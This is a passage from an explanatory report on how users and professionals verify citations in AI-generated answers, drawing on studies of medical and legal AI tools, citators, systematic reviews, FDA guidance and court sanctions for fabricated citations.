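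People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random links also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did, so some people noticed the difference. The second Drug X citation may therefore add little to a reader's trust beyond what the first adds.

Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. This may overstate how much they read, because the study seems to have counted hovering over a citation, which showed its web address, as a check. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

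Checking was associated with lower trust. Ding and colleagues describe this as trust decreasing when people check, but doubt could equally have prompted the check. One of Warren's participants wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, separates being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification. That distinction matters for Warren's results, where nearly everyone opened the evidence but people still chose to use the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong (and 73% when it was right). PaperTrail's users likewise became more wary without editing more.

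The review found that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" do little. Showing sources helps more reliably, probably because it makes checking easier. Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising, though there is less evidence for it. A label such as "often confuses symptoms with relapse" would have helped the Drug X reader far more than a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

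### Full text, passages or an explanation

The material people check an AI's claims against affects which errors they catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people AI-generated claims about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest, and a third against a language model's explanation.

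| Material for checking | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Facts accepted | Wrong facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The times cover only correct judgements. The last column is calculated from the averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the facts in each group were wrong.

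The groups made very different kinds of errors, although their accuracy figures were similar and the differences between those figures could be due to chance. People with an explanation accepted nearly every correct fact and more than half of the wrong ones. People with passages caught the most errors but, by the same calculation, rejected about 16% of the correct facts, compared with 9% for those with the full article. For someone whose job is to find errors, the passages are clearly better than the explanation and take only about eight seconds longer.

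The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage, however. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each fact, but instructed that AI to justify the fact whether it was right or wrong. The AI sometimes objected anyway. A stronger model told to look for mistakes would probably mislead people less. Still, Si and colleagues also found that people tend to follow a single explanation, and a product that asks a model to defend its own answer would create the same problem.

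Passages can also leave out relevant information. For example, the three best-matching paragraphs about Drug X might all mention the 50% reduction but not that the trial ended at 12 weeks. When a fact was a list or a summary, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than those with passages, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

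These results describe people who do check, because Irons and colleagues dropped responses from participants who hadn't opened the material and replaced those who repeatedly left it unopened.

### The price of checking a whole answer

Irons and colleagues gave people the right document, so their 46 seconds is close to the minimum time for the third check. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of checking tools on an article about data. Sessions averaged 24 minutes and produced six verdicts, or about four minutes each, including the time for reading and choosing claims. Checking a report with 30 claims would take 23 minutes at 46 seconds per claim and two hours at four minutes per claim. Many people use an answer engine to save that time.

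Software can check references faster than a person can. *RefVerifier* (2026) takes a median of 11 minutes to check a scientific manuscript, and the manuscripts tested had a median of about 60 claims. It spends most of that time fetching sources, because the outside services it queries restrict access and it has to download PDFs. But it matched claims to the right references only 86% of the time, and someone still has to review its verdicts.

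Readers can save time by checking only the claims that would change what they do. The woman asking about Drug X has one such claim, and an hour is a reasonable time to spend checking it. Professionals may have a duty to check more.

Someone deciding whether to trust a long report can check a random sample of its claims rather than all of them. If one claim in five is unsupported, a sample of five will include at least one unsupported claim about 67% of the time, and a sample of ten about 89% of the time. So a report may still contain many unsupported claims even if all five in a sample check out, but a single failure is a good reason to check the rest.

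## Limits in medicine and law

A doctor or lawyer can find a claim in the cited source and still be wrong to rely on it. A later trial may have overturned the finding, or a higher court may have overruled the case, without any change to the cited passage. In both fields, researchers have also found many citations that do not support the claims they are attached to.

### Sources in medical answers

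SourceCheckup is an automated test of whether the sources in AI answers to medical questions support what the answers claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the research team's account of an early version, describes how it works:

1. The software generates questions like those people ask on medical forums. It bases them on the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, on UpToDate, a reference work for physicians, and on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum.
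2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The software splits the answer into statements.
4. GPT-4 judges whether the sources support each statement.

A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the link beside it leads to a different source. This is more lenient than citation recall, which uses only the statement's own citations.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources supported the statements in seven models' answers, using 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources didn't support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

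Those unsupported statements probably came in clusters. If they were scattered at random, an answer with only three statements would be fully supported about a third of the time, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. The early version of the study suggests that the clusters were in answers to questions based on the Reddit forum. Only 30% of the answers GPT-4 with retrieval gave to those questions were fully supported, well below its results on the other two sources. Patients asking in their own words, who are the least able to notice poor sourcing, therefore got the worst-sourced answers.

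In one error, that model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a source with the opposite conclusion. In another, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type of device. The dose may well be right, but the cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which use less energy.

Physicians also reviewed hundreds of statements and sources to test GPT-4, the automated judge. According to Stanford HAI, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a consensus contains fewer random errors than a single doctor's judgements.

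All of these models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. In the early version, four of the five models gave many web addresses that didn't work, but the one with retrieval did not. The retrieval model's share of unsupported statements was also about 30%, though, so a newer model with web search seems to have done no better on that measure a year later.

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, reports that looking at an AI tool's references gave some physicians "a sense of security". They described checking how reliable each source was and what methods it used. These checks would help them spot a bad source, but not a reputable article on the wrong kind of defibrillator.

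### When retrieval misleads

Searching a good medical database can also make a system's judgements worse. Deka and Singh tested this in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), using 1,752 health claims from five collections, each labelled supported, contradicted or unaddressed. For each claim, their system searched PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), ranked the results and gave a model the titles and abstracts of the best matches.

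The table shows how well language models did when asked only for the label. Scores run from 0 to 1 and weight the three labels equally. The second column shows the share of claims whose known source was among the top ten results.

| Collection | Known source found | Score from the claim alone | Score with PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 89.5% | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 0% | 0.291 | 0.486 |
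| HealthVer | 6.4% | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 0% | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | 4.8% | 0.257 | 0.224 |

Retrieval helped most on PubMedQA, whose questions concern the kind of research that PubMed indexes. It worsened results on PUBHEALTH, which draws on public-health reporting and misinformation. Checking such claims may require a news report or an official guideline. PubMed instead returns abstracts on related subjects, and citing these makes an answer look better sourced than one with no citations.

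Across all five collections, the search found the known source for only 22% of the claims that had one on record. Missed sources are the most obvious limit on any evidence trail, and the live pilot of Conformal Evidence Sets had the same problem. The true figure may be higher, because retrieval clearly helped on SciFact even though it reportedly never found the known source there. Other abstracts may have contained the same evidence, but I also suspect that the identifiers didn't match, because the score was exactly zero on two collections.

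The models did much better when they were given good evidence, so finding evidence was a bigger problem than interpreting it. Their overall score was 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with the retrieved abstracts, and 0.648 with the reference evidence from the dataset.

Small classifiers trained on biomedical text fared worse with retrieval, and their average score fell from 0.547 to 0.386. For one of them, BioBERT, the retrieved abstracts turned right verdicts into wrong ones (28%) about twice as often as they turned wrong verdicts into right ones (14%). The classifiers' higher score without evidence is weaker evidence of skill because they had trained on the same collections and could learn which wordings tend to go with which label, and a verdict reached that way gives a reader nothing to check. About a third of the test claims also shared their reference evidence with other parts of the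 data, but removing those claims did not change the main conclusions.

Deka and Singh recommend searching PubMed only when it suits the claim. In a simulation, the language models' score rose to 0.381 when retrieval was used only for the collections where it had helped. This gain is modest and probably overestimated, since the collections were chosen using the test results.

They also had two master's students in biotechnology rate 100 outputs that included written evidence. The students agreed on whether the verdict was right for 69 of these, and judged only 13 of the 69 (19%) correct. They agreed on the quality of the evidence for 56, and found it at least partly supported in 11. Their agreement was weak (kappa 0.27 for verdicts and 0.39 for evidence). The 19% is also well below the average accuracy of 41% to 50% that the same types of system achieved when scored against the answer key.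 The students probably applied a stricter standard, or the sample was unusually bad.

### Commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both sell AI tools that search their own databases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) asked three of these tools 202 questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

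Eighty questions were general, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or date. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by blocking sunlight from solar panels.

The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support its claim. For example, an answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*. A correct answer without a citation counts as incomplete.

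Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinating on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62%, mainly because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43%, a figure that LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) takes from the same study. A second person independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time (kappa 0.77).

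Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 26% of 350-word answers would contain at least one error. Length could therefore explain more than half of the gap.

Many of the errors were citations of real cases for claims those cases don't support. Westlaw's tool gave an answer that under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court described a company's announcement that it would recognise players' rights in a virtual world, and the tool presented this as the court's own ruling. Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge when asked about notable opinions by a fictional one, Luther A. Wilgarten.

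LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that misusing a real case may be more dangerous than inventing one, because a lawyer has to read the case to find the error.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For example, it answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" by relying on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Of Westlaw's hallucinations, 61% involved faulty reasoning, often about sources that seemed relevant, which a better search would do little to fix.

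The questions were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't show how often the tools err in ordinary use. The rates are also out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. Newer general models have also tended to do better on legal questions. In an earlier Stanford study, GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Llama 2 on 88%. The review LLRX published in February 2026 still used the 2024 results to compare legal tools, which suggests that good independent tests of these products are scarce.

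### Overruled cases and citators

When a court overrules an earlier case, the text of the old opinion doesn't change. An entailment scorer that compares a claim with that text will still correctly rate the claim as supported, even though the claim no longer states the law accurately.

Lawyers check for this with a citator, which lists the later decisions that cite a case and records whether each one followed the case, distinguished it on its facts, criticised it or overruled it. Westlaw's citator is KeyCite and LexisNexis's is Shepard's. A red flag in KeyCite indicates that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. The case may still be good law on others, so the lawyer has to find out which point the flag refers to.

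A citator resembles the support and contradiction sets described earlier, but it usually attaches to a case instead of a claim. It also depends on which courts can overrule which others. Westlaw's AI tool once generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

Checking only the cited case isn't always enough. In an answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which merely describes *Casey* and which no court had overturned, so a lawyer who looked up *Reynolds* in a citator could find nothing wrong. In another answer, the tool described the rule in a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it.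 *Lopez* discusses the old rule, so a passage from it could look like support.

Westlaw's tool sometimes used a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag. If so, it omitted citations for the claims most likely to be wrong. Showing the case with its flag would be much more useful, since the lawyer could see where the rule came from and why not to trust it.

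### Missing, withdrawn and planted sources

Medicine has records of retracted papers but nothing as thorough as a legal citator for findings that later research contradicts. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted a 1998 paper that had suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. A scorer that reads a copy of the original text would still count it as support for that link. The system has to look up the paper's status separately and show it next to the passage.

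Journals don't retract a study just because a better one disagrees with it. Many observational studies found less heart disease among women taking hormone replacement therapy. In 2002, a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women found that the combined form of the therapy didn't protect them and slightly raised their risk. In the earlier studies, women who chose the therapy had tended to be healthier to begin with. Those studies are still in the journals, and a tally that counted every paper once would have wrongly favoured the view that the therapy protects against heart disease.

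Many papers can also rely on a single weak source. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a very short letter reporting that few hospital patients given opioids had become addicted. Hundreds of later papers cited it, most of them as evidence that addiction was rare, and many didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. An evidence trail that included ten of these papers would appear to have ten supporting sources. The journal has since added a warning to the letter, but readers who see only the later papers won't see it.

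Paywalls remove evidence less visibly. Deka and Singh's system used only titles and abstracts, so a limitation that appeared only in the full paper couldn't affect its verdict. Attribution Gradients draws on open-access papers, so it can't show a contradiction from a paper outside that collection. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that people checking health claims may also lack database access, time or expertise. It argues that ordinary citations often show only that a source exists, not that it supports the claim or suits the user's situation.

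People can also plant material for AI systems to find. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites a report that Russian disinformation had been seeded into Western AI systems. The paper's method addresses part of the problem by recording whether the source supporting each individual claim in an answer is credible. An answer that accurately repeats a propaganda site would score badly on this measure.

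Peer review doesn't keep all fake references out of medical papers. *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (Eye on Optics, 2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* screened 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 of them. That is only about one paper in 900, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* adds that the fakes were hard to spot because they were correctly formatted, covered specific topics and named real researchers. They would do the most damage to indirect support, where an AI system cites one paper for what another supposedly found. If the reference to the other paper is fake, a user who looks for the original study won't find one.

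### How systematic reviews find and grade evidence

A systematic review tries to collect every relevant study on a question and judge them together. Reviewers search by type of patient and treatment, usually without naming a result, so they find studies both for and against the treatment. They also check trial registries, where researchers record their plans, because a registered trial with no published results may have had disappointing ones.

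The table compares the main steps with what a typical evidence trail does.

| Systematic review | Automatic evidence trail |
|---|---|
| Defines the patients, treatment and outcomes before searching | Starts from the user's wording |
| Searches several databases and trial registries, and publishes the search terms | Searches the web or one database, often without showing the terms |
| Has two people screen the studies and record why they excluded full papers | Ranks passages by software and gives no reason for leaving one out |
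| Groups papers that report the same trial | Usually counts each paper separately |
| Assesses each study for bias | Scores only how well the text matches the claim |
| Grades the evidence for each important outcome | Gives a verdict on the claim, if anything |

The last step often uses GRADE, which rates certainty from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with one another, concern patients or outcomes other than those in question, or give imprecise results, or if unpublished trials seem to be missing. They can raise it in a few situations, such as when an effect is very large or grows with the dose. The rating covers all the evidence on an outcome, so contrary studies lower it instead of going into a separate column.

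Labelling a passage "contradicts" doesn't show how directly the study addresses the question or how precise its result is. In the invented Drug X example, the 12-week trial measured symptoms, so a reviewer interested in relapse would exclude it or rate it lower as indirect evidence. The year-long trial measured relapse and found almost no difference from placebo. But if half of its 600 patients took the drug, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6 percentage points fewer relapses to 8 points more. That range rules out the claim that Drug X halves relapse but not a small benefit, so a GRADE panel might lower the trial's rating for imprecision.

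Software could take over some of these steps fairly easily. It could use registration numbers to group papers from the same trial, and publishing the search terms would take almost no effort. Judging bias is harder because it requires knowing how the researchers ran the study, which papers often describe badly. Systematic reviews also have limits. They often take more than a year, and a new trial can make one out of date.

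### The FDA's test for clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This nonbinding guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

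To qualify, software has to meet four criteria. The fourth, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations for a diagnosis or treatment decision. A company can still sell software that doesn't meet this criterion, but it may have to follow the rules for medical devices.

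A list of sources doesn't meet the criterion on its own. Frier Levitt reports that the FDA also recommends stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the software should also supply relevant information about the patient and point out what is known and unknown. Links to passages would give a doctor part of the basis for a recommendation, but she couldn't learn from them whether the trials excluded patients like hers or whether the search had turned up a contrary study.

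Even a very good evidence trail may not help users check an answer when a decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now treats urgency as part of the fourth criterion because the agency thinks software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review. The defibrillator answer shows why this makes sense, since nobody treating a cardiac arrest has time to read the source. But the guidance doesn't settle which decisions count as time-critical.

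The criterion, as summarised, concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, not what they do with it, so a product with excellent links could qualify even if hardly anyone opened them. Because ordinary users rarely click on sources, regulators would do well to ask for evidence that doctors using the product notice planted errors.

This exemption doesn't cover tools for patients. The FDA states that its existing digital health policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. Covington criticises the new guidance for not addressing consumer tools and AI. The regulatory status of a general chatbot that answers a patient's question with links is therefore uncertain, and adding better links wouldn't resolve it.

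### What courts expect of lawyers

US courts hold lawyers responsible for checking their filings, whatever tools they used. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a federal case in Oregon in which lawyers filed briefs citing cases that didn't exist. The court found that they hadn't checked the citations with a conventional citator. It struck the briefs and didn't let the lawyers refile them, even though one of the clients may have helped to produce the fake citations.

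Other courts have taken the same position. In New York's first appellate decision on the subject, the court imposed a $5,000 sanction. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* reports that the court held that using AI does not lessen the duty to verify, though it did not object to AI itself. In Pennsylvania, a federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal aid provider over at least eight false citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

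These cases are becoming much more common. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a page by the legal software vendor Vaquill AI, lists 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. The counts come from researcher Damien Charlotin's database. Some of the increase may be because judges and opponents are looking harder for such cases.

Lawyers now have a reason to check their opponents' filings for fabricated citations. In a case the ABA Journal discusses, a court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It also refused to award attorney fees to the other side, partly because those lawyers hadn't alerted the court and seemed to have learned of the problem only from the court's order.

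Most of the recorded cases involve fabricated citations, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. An answer engine that links only to real documents would prevent many of these, but it wouldn't prevent a lawyer from citing *Robers* for the opposite of what the court held. The database probably undercounts such errors, because a judge can discover an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that it was misstated. Courts do punish the misstatements they find. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the misconduct included misrepresenting the record as well as citing fake cases, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

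The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit wrote in a precedential order, quoted by Steptoe, that a competent and diligent attorney "must also read and reason", which no display of sources can do for a lawyer. A tool could speed up the reading by opening each case at the relevant paragraph, with the case's citator flags beside it. The lawyer would still have to read enough of the case to know whether that paragraph is the court's holding, a losing argument or a rule the court is about to reject.
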